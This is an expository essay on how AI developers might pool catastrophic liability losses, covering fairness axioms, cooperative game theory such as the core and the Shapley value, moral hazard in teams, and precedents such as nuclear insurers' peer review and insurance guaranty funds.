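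Together, the two fairness axioms also exclude ordinary insurance. An insurer brings no loss of its own to the pool, so risk fairness prevents it from ever paying anything and actuarial fairness prevents it from earning a fee. Jiao and colleagues accept this because setting such a fee requires knowledge of the parties that their platform lacks. But a pool of three known companies has little reason to accept the same restriction. If A is willing to pay more than $12bn in a terrible year in return for a good fee, the deal does not seem to wrong anyone.

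Risk anonymity is harder to accept when the members know what happened. Suppose C ignores a warning from its engineers and an accident follows. A still pays $1.97bn, the same as if the accident were its own. The retention in the shipowners' clubs departs from this axiom, while the assessments on American nuclear operators come closer to it.

The argument for ignoring the source of a loss is that it helps every member before any accident happens. If A's bill depends on who had the accident, replacing it with its average for each possible total loss keeps A's expected cost the same and reduces its spread or leaves it the same. The same is true for B and C. This argument assumes that the change doesn't affect accident rates, and it leaves aside responsibility for causing harm, which may matter to the members for its own sake.

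Operational anonymity prevents a group of companies from changing other members' bills by moving risks among its subsidiaries. If losses were split equally among firms, a merger of B and C would raise A's share from a third to a half. Under conditional mean sharing, the merged firm would owe $10.03bn after one accident and A would still owe $1.97bn. However, a real merger would also make B's $20bn available to pay C's liabilities, so A would be less likely to face the cost of C's default. A might reasonably expect a lower bill as a result, but operational anonymity rules that out.

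The four axioms together can also leave the pool sharing nothing. Suppose that an accident would cost $12.1bn at A, $12.2bn at B and $12.4bn at C. Every possible total now shows which members had accidents, so each member's average loss, conditional on the total, is its actual loss. If C has an accident, it owes the full $12.4bn, which it cannot pay. Jiao and colleagues call this property backtracking. They prove that the other three axioms lead to it even without risk anonymity, unless the rule uses an outside source of randomness.

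In the same example, A pays $12.1bn if the total is $12.1bn and nothing if the total is $12.2bn. Efficient rules normally make everyone pay more as the total rises. Jiao and colleagues prove that no rule can always do this, satisfy operational anonymity, and charge nothing to members without risk. A practical pool could round each loss to the nearest billion before sharing it and leave the remainder with the member who incurred it. This would restore nearly all the benefit of pooling, though the rule would be less mathematically pure.

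### Fair beforehand, unfair afterwards

All the standards so far apply largely ex ante, before anyone knows who will be unlucky. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether that is the right time to judge a rule. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a society follows expected utility theory and accepts whatever everyone prefers beforehand, it must rank its options by a weighted sum of individual expected utilities.

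Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's approach in 1967 with an example that can be adapted to a pool. Suppose that either A or B must pay a bill that they cannot split, and that the two are alike in every relevant way. Harsanyi's sum is the same whether A pays for certain or a coin toss decides who pays. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better because it gives both a chance of not paying. But under expected utility theory, if "A pays" and "B pays" are equally good, a coin toss between them is exactly as good as either.

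*Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015) describes the dilemma that followed. Diamond's ex ante approach relaxes social rationality. Peter Hammond and John Broome's ex post approach evaluates final outcomes and keeps social rationality, but it can mean rejecting a plan that every individual prefers.

Using a lottery to make the division fair also increases risk. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) considers two institutions that use the same risk measure and toss a coin to decide who takes which loss. It defines the fairness premium as the resulting increase in their combined measured risk. Suppose one of two firms, each with a risk tolerance of $4bn, must pay $12bn. If they know who will pay, their risk-adjusted costs add up to $12bn. If a coin decides, each firm's risk-adjusted cost is $9.42bn and the sum is $18.84bn, so the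 premium is $6.84bn. The firms can eliminate it by agreeing that the winner pays the loser $6bn. This splits the loss equally, so they are treated alike both before and after the toss. Diamond's problem is therefore most serious for burdens that money cannot divide, such as the loss of a life.

Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes a compromise, the expected equally distributed equivalent. For each possible outcome, we find the level of well-being that would be just as good overall if everyone had it, then average those levels according to their probabilities. For losses, we can give extra weight to large burdens by squaring the three members' payments, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A year in which one member pays $12bn and the others nothing is then as bad as one in which each pays $6.93bn. Unlike Diamond, Fleurbaey sees no difference between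 drawing lots for the bill and having A pay for certain, since everybody knows that exactly one member will be hit.

When risk creates no inequality, the criterion instead works like an ex ante one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all three members pay $12bn each and a 50% chance that none of them pays. The equivalent is either $12bn or nothing, and its average is $6bn. This is better than the $6.93bn of the lottery, although every member would rather have a one-in-three chance of paying $12bn than a one-in-two chance. An ex post criterion can therefore favor a plan that is worse for each member beforehand, because no member bears a loss alone. That seems unacceptable for a commercial pool, whose members can refuse to join, but a government that must live with the outcome could see it differently.

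On the ex ante view, A cannot complain after an unlucky year if its terms were actuarially fair, since all the members accepted the same kind of gamble. Even in a fair pool, though, the results may look uneven over time. If accident rates stay constant for 20 years, there is about a 52% chance that A, the safest member, will pay for others' accidents at least once and receive nothing, because it never has an accident of its own.

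A disappointing history is not enough to show that the bargain was unfair, but some complaints would still be valid. A could object that C hid a known defect, or that the pool used accident rates that its own evidence already contradicted. A could also object that the law forced it to join, and so it never accepted the gamble. Actuarial fairness on average is hardly an adequate reply to that last complaint if A would have chosen to keep its own risk.

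### What people do with chosen and unchosen risks

Experiments suggest that many people hold neither view in pure form. Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013), in *Just Luck*, tested whether people judge risk-taking by the opportunities beforehand or the outcomes afterwards. According to the working-paper version (Cappelen and colleagues, 2010), 119 students at a Norwegian business school took part. The 78 "stakeholders" chose between a safe sum and an even chance of 800 kroner or nothing. The safe sum was 400, 300, 200 or 25 kroner. The researchers then pooled the earnings of each pair who had faced the same choice, and asked participants to divide the total. The other 41 students were impartial spectators, who divided other people's money for a fixed fee.

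Spectators divided the money equally in more than 40% of cases when a lucky risk-taker was paired with an unlucky one, but in only about 20% when a risk-taker was paired with someone who had chosen the safe sum. The researchers estimated that about 40% of participants held the ex ante view and left earnings unchanged, while about 30% wanted to equalise all outcomes. The rest held people responsible for their choices but not for their luck. The cost of avoiding the risk did not affect what unlucky risk-takers received, which averaged about 30% of the total whether the safe sum was 300 kroner or 25.

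In the pool, the intermediate view would support sharing losses among developers that took similar risks, but not between a cautious developer and one that took greater risks. However, the students in the experiment were in a very different position from companies. They divided gains of at most 1,600 kroner a pair, or about $250, anonymously and only once, with no contract. Developers would negotiate over losses in advance, with lawyers, and their managers answer to shareholders. The stakeholders divided the money equally in only about 20% of cases and mostly took everything otherwise, even though the researchers attributed the same ideas of fairness to them as to the spectators in their model. The findings are probably a better guide to how the public would judge a pool's decisions than to how its members would vote.

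People also seem to apply responsibility more broadly than the theory does. In *Luck, choice and responsibility*, Mollerstrom, Reme and Sørensen (2015) had spectators decide how much to compensate people for controllable and uncontrollable bad luck. Many of those who chose partial compensation considered the person's choices more than the cause of the loss. Their help with uncontrollable bad luck depended on an unrelated decision the person had made about controllable risk. By that standard, if C had launched a product recklessly, it could receive less sympathy after an unrelated accident that no developer could have prevented.

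People may share differently when they decide before the outcome. Tausch and Cettolin (2013), in *Risk taking and risk sharing does responsibility matter?*, let participants decide how much risk to share with a partner. On average, participants shared as much when people chose their own risks as when the experimenters assigned them. But they systematically adjusted their sharing to the partner's exposure only when the risks were chosen. This somewhat supports pricing a member's risk by how much the member controls it, which neither the proportional rule nor conditional mean sharing does.

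*Choice and personal responsibility* (Cappelen, Fest and colleagues, 2016) found that spectators accepted much more inequality between people when those people had made a merely nominal or forced choice, even though such choices fail the minimal conditions philosophers usually set for holding people responsible. If outsiders judge firms in the same way, A would get little sympathy for a costly year in a pool it had formally agreed to join, even if it had had no realistic alternative.

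## Stability: why members join, stay and admit others

A developer with a realistic alternative will compare its bill in the pool with what it would pay elsewhere. A could pay for its own cover, or it could leave with B and form a smaller pool. Cooperative game theory, which studies such choices, starts from the cost c(S) of each coalition S. A coalition is any group that could pool by itself, including a single developer. Here c(S) is the lowest yearly cost at which the group could cover all its members' losses, by bearing some and insuring the rest. Suppose the costs are as follows:

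| Coalition | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cover, $bn a year | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The three developers would pay $1.5bn in total if they bought cover separately, so a joint pool saves $0.4bn. Each time a developer joins others instead of buying its own cover, the total falls by $0.2bn.

A voluntary pool must at least satisfy individual rationality, which means that no member pays more than it would alone, or x_i ≤ c({i}), where x_i is member i's yearly payment. Equal shares of $1.1bn come to $0.367bn each, more than the $0.3bn A would pay alone, so A leaves. B and C then split $1.0bn equally. B's $0.5bn share is exactly what it would pay alone, so B has no reason to stay either.

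Individual rationality doesn't prevent groups from leaving. If A paid $0.25bn, B $0.45bn and C $0.40bn, each would pay less than it would alone. But A and B would be paying $0.70bn between them for cover that they could arrange for $0.60bn. The core is the set of divisions that give no group such a reason to leave:

x_A + x_B + x_C = c(ABC), and Σ x_i ≤ c(S) for every coalition S, summing over its members

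The core also sets a minimum for each member. Since A and B will pay at most $0.6bn together, C must pay at least $0.5bn, which is what C adds to the cost of covering the other two. By the same reasoning, A must pay at least $0.1bn and B at least $0.3bn. The members can divide the remaining $0.2bn however they like. Csóka and Pintér (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation*, point out that these minimums give the core a meaning even where nobody can leave, because every group must cover at least the cost it adds.

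If shares are proportional to expected loss, A pays $0.183bn, B $0.367bn and C $0.55bn. This division is in the core, meaning that no member or group of members would pay less by leaving. The smallest margin is for A and B, who pay $0.55bn together and would pay $0.6bn as a separate pair.

### The Shapley value

Another way to divide the cost is to imagine the members joining one at a time, with each paying what it adds. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value takes the average over all orders. In a pool of n members, member i pays

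φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition S without i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i, if all orders are equally likely. Three developers can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds, $bn | B adds, $bn | C adds, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
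| A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A, C, B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, C, A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C, B, A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.167 | 0.367 | 0.567 |

The Shapley value is in the core here too. Each developer pays its minimum plus an equal share of the remaining $0.2bn. Compared with proportional shares, this moves about $17m a year from A's bill to C's.

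### When a stable division exists

Some cost games have an empty core, meaning that no division of the cost is stable. This would be the case if covering all three developers cost $1.25bn instead of $1.1bn. In a stable division, no pair pays more than it would cost to cover that pair alone, so the three pairs' payments add up to at most 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 = $2.4bn. That total counts each developer twice, so the three developers together would pay at most $1.2bn, which is less than the $1.25bn needed.

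Blier-Wong and Lauzier prove that this cannot happen when every member uses a convex risk measure and the members can make cash payments to one another. Every possible coalition then has a nonempty core. For three developers, the main step of the proof is short. Suppose each pair has worked out the best division of its own losses. Let each developer bear half of what it would bear in one of its pairs and half of what it would bear in the other. These amounts add up to the three developers' total loss, and by convexity, no member's mixture costs it more than the average of the two parts. Therefore

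c(ABC) ≤ ½ [c(AB) + c(AC) + c(BC)]

In the example, $1.1bn is below $1.2bn. The same argument gives an inequality for any other weighting of coalitions in which, for each member, the weights of the coalitions that include it add up to one. Bondareva and Shapley proved that the core is nonempty exactly when all these inequalities hold.

The result assumes that members would face the same losses inside and outside the pool, which may be false for C because it can't pay a full judgment. If C can operate without insurance and cares only about its average cost, staying out costs it only the $0.21bn a year calculated earlier. A and B could cover themselves for a total of $0.6bn. The three would then pay $0.81bn outside the joint pool and $1.1bn inside it, so no division of the $1.1bn could keep them all in. A law requiring C to hold full cover would restore the core.

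### Admitting a new member

Suppose A and B already have a pool and split its $0.6bn cost equally. If C joins on the same terms, A and B will each pay $0.367bn instead of $0.3bn. They would refuse to admit C, although doing so would save the three developers $0.2bn in total.

A rule is entry-monotone if no existing member loses when another joins. The rule must specify a payment x_i(S) for each member i of every coalition S that might form, with x_i(T) ≤ x_i(S) whenever T contains S. If an entry-monotone rule also divides each coalition's full cost among its members, its allocation is in the core. A group that would pay c(S) on its own pays no more than that in a larger pool, so it has no reason to leave.

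Blier-Wong and Lauzier focus on two rules that a pool could write into its constitution without knowing who might apply later. One is the proportional-cost rule, which gives each member a fixed weight and divides the pool's cost in proportion. It is entry-monotone exactly when the cost per unit of weight never rises as members join. In the example, weights equal to expected losses meet this condition. Cover costs $2.50 per dollar of expected loss for A alone, $2.08 for B alone and $1.94 for C alone, but $1.67 for any pair and $1.53 for all three. Equal weights don't meet it, because the cost per member rises from $0.3bn to $0.367bn when C joins A and B.

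When members' shares of the losses are based on their expected losses, two conditions together are enough to make the pool stable. First, the pool's loss per dollar of expected loss must become less spread out as members join. Second, the larger pool must be at least as willing as the smaller one to bear a given loss per dollar of expected loss. The second condition always holds if the pool measures risk by Expected Shortfall. The first can fail if two members' losses offset each other perfectly and a newcomer adds losses that aren't offset.

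Their other rule uses market prices, as in Aase's model, but recalculates them from the current members' risks and preferences. The resulting allocation is always in the core, but the rule is entry-monotone only if the new prices never raise an existing member's total cost. Blier-Wong and Lauzier show that the rule meets this condition for a broad class of risk measures, including Expected Shortfall, when all members' losses rise and fall together. Diversification is then impossible, so a newcomer can help only by adding capacity. Each member pays what its own loss would cost if the whole pool could share it, and an extra member can only lower that cost.

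The risk tolerances assumed earlier ($8bn, $4bn and $2bn) provide a harder test, because A now brings capacity as well as risk. The lowest risk-adjusted cost is $0.61bn a year for A and B, $0.90bn for A and C, $1.77bn for B and C, and $1.12bn for all three. Suppose A and B are considering whether to admit C:

| Risk-adjusted cost, $bn a year | A, without C | A, with C | B, without C | B, with C |
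|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarially fair payments | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Market prices | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Proportional to expected loss | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Under actuarially fair payments, C covers its expected loss but pays A and B nothing for the extra uncertainty, so both would reject C. Under market prices, they are paid for carrying C's risk. *On the Expansion of Risk Pooling* (Anthropelos, Feng and Kim, 2026) finds the same contrast in a model of pools with normally distributed losses, where existing members accept very risky newcomers only under market pricing. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, with the same title (2024), reinsurance can make members less willing to accept such a newcomer, because they must share with the reinsurer the gain from insuring it.

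But market prices fail if the developers join in a different order. When A and C are the only members, A earns enough from carrying C's risk for a net gain of $0.09bn a year. When B joins, it competes with A to carry that risk, and A's gain falls to $0.02bn. A would therefore prefer to keep B out, even though B's entry lowers the total cost. The proportional rule passes for every order of entry in this case, so it is the better choice for these three developers if they expect the pool to grow.

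Several familiar rules for dividing savings can leave an existing member worse off when a newcomer joins, because the newcomer makes that member easier to replace. Blier-Wong and Lauzier give an example in which members 1 and 3 save 0.5 by pooling, and the Shapley value gives each of them 0.25. Member 2, whose losses are identical to member 1's, then joins. The total saving stays at 0.5, but member 1's share falls to 1/12 under the Shapley value and to zero under the nucleolus, the division that makes the most dissatisfied group as well off as possible.

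The Shapley value is always entry-monotone if a newcomer saves at least as much by joining a pool as by joining any smaller group of its members. The costs of cover at the start of this section meet that condition, but Blier-Wong and Lauzier think that risk pools rarely do. They tested five rules on three members whose chances of a loss were 30%, 40% and 50%, changing only how the losses moved together. With independent losses, every rule except actuarial fairness was entry-monotone. When all three losses moved together, only market prices and the Shapley value were entry-monotone. No rule was entry-monotone when two members' losses moved together and the third's moved in the opposite direction.

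*The Monoclus of a Coalitional Game* introduces four further rules that are entry-monotone whenever the costs allow any entry-monotone rule. These rules set payments for all possible coalitions at once, so a pool would need to know its potential members in advance.

### Stability against rewards for improvement

A pool might also want to be sure that a member never pays more because it has become cheaper to cover. Csóka and Pintér show that no rule can promise this and always stay in the core. They study how a firm should divide its risk capital among its divisions, using a coherent risk measure, one of a class that includes Expected Shortfall. The mathematics is the same for a pool whose members share one such measure. They consider three conditions:

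1. Core compatibility: the division is always in the core.
2. Equal treatment: two members that add the same cost to every coalition pay the same.
3. Strong monotonicity: if the cost that a member adds to each coalition falls or stays the same, its payment does not rise.

No rule satisfies all three for every set of risks. The proof first shows that the Shapley value is the only rule that divides the full cost and satisfies equal treatment and strong monotonicity. Any set of coalition costs is a sum of components, each a saving or extra cost that arises only when every member of a particular group is present. Csóka and Pintér start from a case where all members are interchangeable, so equal treatment requires an equal split, and then change one component at a time. A member outside that component's group still adds the same cost to every coalition, so strong monotonicity keeps its payment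 the same. Members who belong to the groups of all the components changed so far are still interchangeable, so they must split the rest equally. Only one set of payments is therefore possible at each step, and the Shapley value produces it.

The Shapley value can be outside the core. In Csóka and Pintér's example, divisions 1 and 2 can save 1 together, and so can divisions 2 and 3. Divisions 1 and 3 save nothing without division 2, and all three together save only 1. The Shapley value gives division 2 two-thirds of the saving and the others one-sixth each. Divisions 1 and 2 then receive 5/6 between them, less than the 1 they could save without division 3.

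With the risk tolerances used above, the three developers have the same problem. The Shapley value would give A a net gain of $0.95bn a year and leave B and C with a combined cost of $2.07bn, although they could pool without A for $1.77bn. A is very valuable to C when C is alone, and the Shapley value rewards A for that even though B could provide much of the same benefit. Csóka and Pintér cite simulations in which the Shapley value was also outside the core in about 40–60% of randomly generated cases with three or four divisions.

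Giving up equal treatment would not resolve the conflict, which is between the core and strong monotonicity. If some rule satisfied those two conditions, a pool could apply it with the members' roles exchanged in every possible way and average the results. The average would satisfy all three conditions, which the theorem rules out.

In one of Csóka and Pintér's examples, a firm has five divisions and measures risk by its largest possible loss. The core contains only one allocation of the firm's value, which gives division 2 a value of 0. Division 2 then performs worse in one of 19 scenarios, or merely reports that it would. The firm's total value falls from 12 to 11, but the core again contains only one allocation, which now gives division 2 a value of 1. Every core rule would have to reward division 2 for the worse result, whether real or only reported.

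A rule is coalitionally monotonic if, when one coalition becomes cheaper to cover and the costs of all the others stay the same, no member of that coalition pays more. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, prove that infinitely many core rules have this property with three members, but that none has it with four or more. A, B and C could therefore adopt such a rule, but could not be sure of keeping the property after admitting a fourth developer.

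Which condition to give up depends largely on whether members can leave. If the law requires developers to belong to one pool, they can't leave to form another, and the Shapley value's reward for improvement may matter more than core membership. A voluntary pool has less choice, because a rule outside the core gives some members a reason to leave. It could use the nucleolus, which is in the core whenever the core is nonempty and also treats equals equally. It could then check whether any member's planned safety improvement would raise that member's bill. This means recalculating at most seven coalition costs for a pool of three members, or 31 for a pool of five. Estimating those costs would be harder, since a developer that knows its own risk better than the others do may gain by misreporting it.

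## Keeping members careful when losses are shared

The divisions discussed so far took accident rates as fixed, but a developer can change its risk as well as misreport it. Suppose C could cut its chance of an accident from 3% to 1% by spending $0.15bn a year on extra testing. The expected loss would fall by 2% of $12bn, or $0.24bn a year, which is $0.09bn more than the testing costs. Whether C buys the testing depends on how much of the $0.24bn saving would go to C.

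| | C's payment after its own accident, $bn | C's yearly saving from testing, $bn | C's gain after paying for the testing, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 7 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Shares by tolerance, fixed side payment | 1.71 | 0.034 | −0.116 |
| Shares by tolerance, side payment that tracks C's risk | 1.71 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

C buys the testing only under the last arrangement, in which the pool recalculates C's side payment from its current risk. Testing then cuts the payment from $0.257bn to $0.051bn a year, and C saves the other $0.034bn on its share of its own accident losses.

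### The judgment-proof problem and moral hazard

Outside a pool, C is judgment-proof, and it refuses the testing because it ignores the $5bn of a judgment that it could never pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. In his model, a party liable for all the harm it causes takes no care if its assets are low enough, and takes more care as they rise. C would buy the testing if it had at least $7.5bn to lose, because 2% of $7.5bn is $0.15bn.

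A judgment-proof firm may also take up activities it should avoid. C bears only $0.21bn of its $0.36bn expected loss, so it would release a model that earned it $0.3bn a year, even though the expected harm is greater.

Whether C tests also depends on the liability rule. The figures above assume strict liability, under which C pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, C pays only if it failed to take the care that the law requires. If courts treat the testing as required care, C will test, because testing costs $0.15bn and leaves it owing nothing after an accident, while skipping the testing exposes it to an expected bill of 3% of $7bn, or $0.21bn. Shavell proves that negligence rules generally have this advantage for parties whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm they could cause. But courts must be able to judge what care was appropriate, and the victims of a careful firm's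 accident get nothing.

In the pool, C can pay its whole share, so it is no longer judgment-proof. It now refuses the testing because of moral hazard, since A and B bear six-sevenths of its losses. The two problems need different remedies. If C had $40bn instead of $7bn, it would buy the testing when outside the pool, but inside a pool with fixed side payments the testing would still save it only $0.034bn.

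All this assumes that C cares only about its average cost. If C instead has the risk tolerance of $2bn assumed earlier, then on its own it would value the testing at about $0.79bn a year and would buy it, even though it could pay only $7bn of a judgment. In the pool, it would value the testing at about $0.05bn a year and would not buy it. Pooling could therefore lead a cautious firm to drop a precaution it would have taken on its own.

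Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. Testing saves C $0.14bn outside a pool. Inside one, it saves C $0.24bn if the pool can see the testing and adjust the price, but only $0.034bn if it can't.

### Holmström's theorem

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that part of this conflict is unavoidable. He studied teams whose members' efforts combine to produce a single output. Nobody can observe the separate efforts, so each member's pay can depend only on the total. He proved that no rule that pays out exactly the whole output can make efficient effort an equilibrium, where no member gains by changing its own effort alone. A pool has the same problem with losses if it can observe only its total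 loss and collects exactly that amount from its members.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a short argument for smooth rules. Let x be the output, a_i member i's effort, v_i(a_i) the cost of that effort and s_i(x) the member's pay. Effort is efficient when one more unit adds as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

The member, however, compares the cost with the increase in its own pay:

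s_i′(x) × ∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

Both equations hold only if s_i′(x) = 1, which means each member receives all of an extra dollar of output. But the members' pay adds up to x, so the slopes s_i′(x) add up to 1, and with two or more members they can't all equal 1.

Border calls this a "fake proof" because it doesn't cover rules with sudden jumps, such as a heavy fine for missing a target. His full proof covers them too. Suppose one member slacks a little and output falls by a small amount ε. Near the efficient level, the effort saved is also worth about ε, so the member's pay must fall by at least about ε to deter slacking. Since nobody knows who slacked, everyone's pay must fall by that much. Total pay for n members must then fall by about n × ε, although there is only ε less to hand out.

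Each of the three developers should therefore face the whole cost of any extra loss. The pool would then have to collect $3 for every $1 of loss, but shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 collect only $1. This version of the theorem leaves out chance, which also affects accidents, but with fixed shares the arithmetic is the same for expected losses.

Holmström's solution is to let the members' total payments exceed the loss, with an outside party keeping the excess. After a $12bn accident, each of the three developers would pay $12bn. The victims would receive $12bn of the $36bn, and the outsider would keep the other $24bn. In return, the outsider could pay the developers a fixed sum every year. If C could pay the $12bn, it would then face the full cost of its own accidents and would buy the testing.

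That condition fails for C, and the scheme has other serious defects. Each developer would bear the full loss from every member's accidents, so the scheme would not share risk. The outsider would gain $24bn from every accident, so it would be a poor choice to supervise safety. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that a scheme with an outsider does not generally achieve the best result when members are risk averse. He finds that a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one after a bad result, works in more situations than any other contract without an outsider. Developers are unlikely to sign such a contract if they formed the pool to avoid ruinous bills.

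The theorem matters most when nobody can tell whose act caused a loss. If criminals used models from all three developers to plan one attack, the pool might see only the $12bn of damage. If it can trace an accident to C, it can charge C more than the others, and the proof no longer applies. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a general condition for this. Apart from exceptional cases, a team can reach efficient effort without an outsider, and without fining members more than they have, exactly when

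(a_1 + … + a_n) / (n − 1) < m

Here a_i is the number of separate decisions member i makes about effort, and m is the number of separate results the team can measure. If each of the three developers makes one decision about care, the left side is 1.5, so the pool must measure at least two results. Measuring the total loss gives one result, which is too few, but measuring each developer's losses separately gives three, which is enough. If each developer makes two decisions, the left side rises to 3, and three results are no longer enough.

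A pool that wants careful members therefore has to look at the source of each loss, which Borch's clerk ignores.

### Making an accident cost C more

One way to restore C's incentive is to make it pay more after its own accident. This will lead C to buy the testing only if its accident costs it at least $7.5bn, which a retention can't achieve because C has only $7bn. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) considers making the firm that has the accident pay everything it has before the others contribute, but this gives C the same $0.14bn saving it had alone. A retention works better for A, which has $40bn, but the more a member retains, the less risk the pool shares.

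The pool could instead pay the victims at once and have C repay the money over several years, as Friedman also suggests. C would have to repay about $5.8bn in present value, on top of its $1.71bn share, for the testing to be worth buying. Its future profits might cover this, but they may be small after it has caused a $12bn accident. In that case, A and B would be lending to a weak borrower, and C, with little left to lose, might take greater risks to recover.

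The threat of expulsion after an accident would change C's decision only if C valued its place in the pool at $5.8bn or more. That is plausible if the law forbids developers to operate without cover. Otherwise, C might leave and keep operating uninsured. American law also limits the pool's power to expel members. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a mutual could not exclude AI companies arbitrarily, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from the rules against boycotts.

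Experience rating adjusts a member's premium according to its past claims. It is useful for frequent losses, such as car accidents, but catastrophes are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of care. Suppose the pool thinks there is a 50% chance that C has bought the testing. A decade without an accident has a 90% chance if C tests and a 74% chance if it doesn't, so a clean decade raises the pool's estimate of the probability that C tests only from 50% to 55%. It would take about 144 accident-free years to reach 95%. An accident is stronger evidence, since it is three times as likely without the testing, but it comes only after the harm has happened.

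### Observing care before an accident

The pool can avoid this wait by examining what members do. A premium based on an inspection can change C's decision without being perfectly accurate. C buys the testing if its premium falls by at least 56% of the amount by which testing reduces the expected loss C transfers to the others. C refuses if inspectors recognise less than that, or if the pool bases the premium on C's revenue alone.

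A safety condition is simpler to enforce because the pool only has to check whether C did what it promised. Suppose the pool pays the victims in full but recovers up to $7bn from C if an investigation finds that C skipped the testing. C complies if an investigation would detect skipped testing at least 73% of the time. Paying the victims first is important because if the pool refused the claim, as insurers sometimes do when a customer breaks the terms of a policy, C's victims would be $5bn short.

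Safety conditions can also become outdated or a mere formality. But Trout reports that cyber insurers have agreed on some that have lasted, including multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. They have also moved from annual questionnaires to continuous scans of their customers' systems.

The other members have a financial reason to do some of this monitoring. C's testing would save A $0.137bn a year and B $0.069bn, because they bear most of C's losses. A could cover C's $0.116bn loss on the testing and still save money. A could also give C a safety technique it had developed for its own models. Without a pool, A would gain from C's lower accident rate only if an accident at C would damage the whole industry's reputation.

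However, monitoring has its own free-rider problem. B would like A to pay for the inspectors, and each member of a larger pool gains less from monitoring because it bears less of the others' losses. If ten members shared losses equally, C's testing would save each of the others only $0.024bn a year. Rivals may also refuse to show one another their models, or quietly agree not to ask difficult questions.

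### Peer review among nuclear operators

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants against common standards. According to a description published by the NRC, they did so because they recognised that the actions of any one utility affected all the others. They gave INPO authority to press individual members for changes, but each utility remained solely responsible for the safety of its own plants.

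INPO reports the results of its reviews to chief executives in person. In its first 15 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, it sometimes persuaded companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes one executive as saying, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," and describes peers challenging chief executives about their decisions and results.

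The reviews also affect what operators pay for insurance, because the industry's collective insurer considers INPO's numerical score for a plant when setting its price, according to World Nuclear News. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, covers damage to the operators' own property, whereas the layers described earlier cover harm to other people. The NRC requires at least $1.06bn of property insurance for each reactor site, to pay for making the site safe after an accident, and only NEIL provides it. An operator that lost NEIL's cover would therefore have difficulty running its reactor lawfully, so the threat of losing it is far stronger than in an ordinary insurance market.

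NEIL can also charge its members more after large losses. Its 2001 policy for the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, set a premium of $1,323,600 and allowed NEIL to collect up to a further $6,618,000, five times the premium (Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001)). More recently, Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* gives the limit as ten times the annual premium. NEIL had never used this power when that article appeared. Members need an investment-grade credit rating or must provide collateral, so NEIL can expect them to pay. NEIL also has a panel of nuclear engineers to support its loss-prevention work.

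Trout credits insurers with much of the improvement in American nuclear safety, where critical incidents have fallen more than tenfold. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from insurance or peer review. Federal regulators tightened their own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and there was no comparable group of American reactors outside INPO. The descriptions of INPO's influence also come largely from people in the industry.

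Peer review was probably easier for utilities than it would be for AI developers. Most American utilities were regional monopolies when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began, so a company lost little by teaching another how to run a reactor well. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from one developer could learn things at another that would help the inspector's own company overtake it.

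### What happened when insurers had to cover one another

American insurance guaranty funds spread losses among insurers without much peer review. When an insurer fails, the fund in each affected state pays its customers' claims, up to a limit, and recovers the shortfall from the surviving insurers. Their assessments depend on how much business they do in the state, not on how risky they are. *The Impact of Introducing Insurance Guaranty Schemes on Pricing and Capital Structure* notes that when insurers are charged only after a failure, the failed insurer, which may have been the riskiest, typically pays nothing.

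States introduced most of these funds at different times between 1969 and 1982, so researchers can compare insurers' behaviour before and after each law with less risk of mistaking a nationwide change for an effect of the funds. Mayers, Lee and Smith (1996), in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, found that property and liability insurers held riskier investments after the laws came into force. The increase was statistically significant only for insurers owned by shareholders, not for mutuals, which are owned by their customers. This fits the idea that owners who are also customers have less to gain from taking risks with the insurer's money, though the finding is about investments, not accident prevention.

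Bohn and Hall (1999), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, looked for risk-taking among insurers close to failure. An insurer receives premiums before it pays claims, so selling more policies is a way of borrowing from customers. Customers would avoid a weak insurer or demand a large discount if there were no guaranty fund, but when there is one, they have little reason to check whether the insurer is weak.

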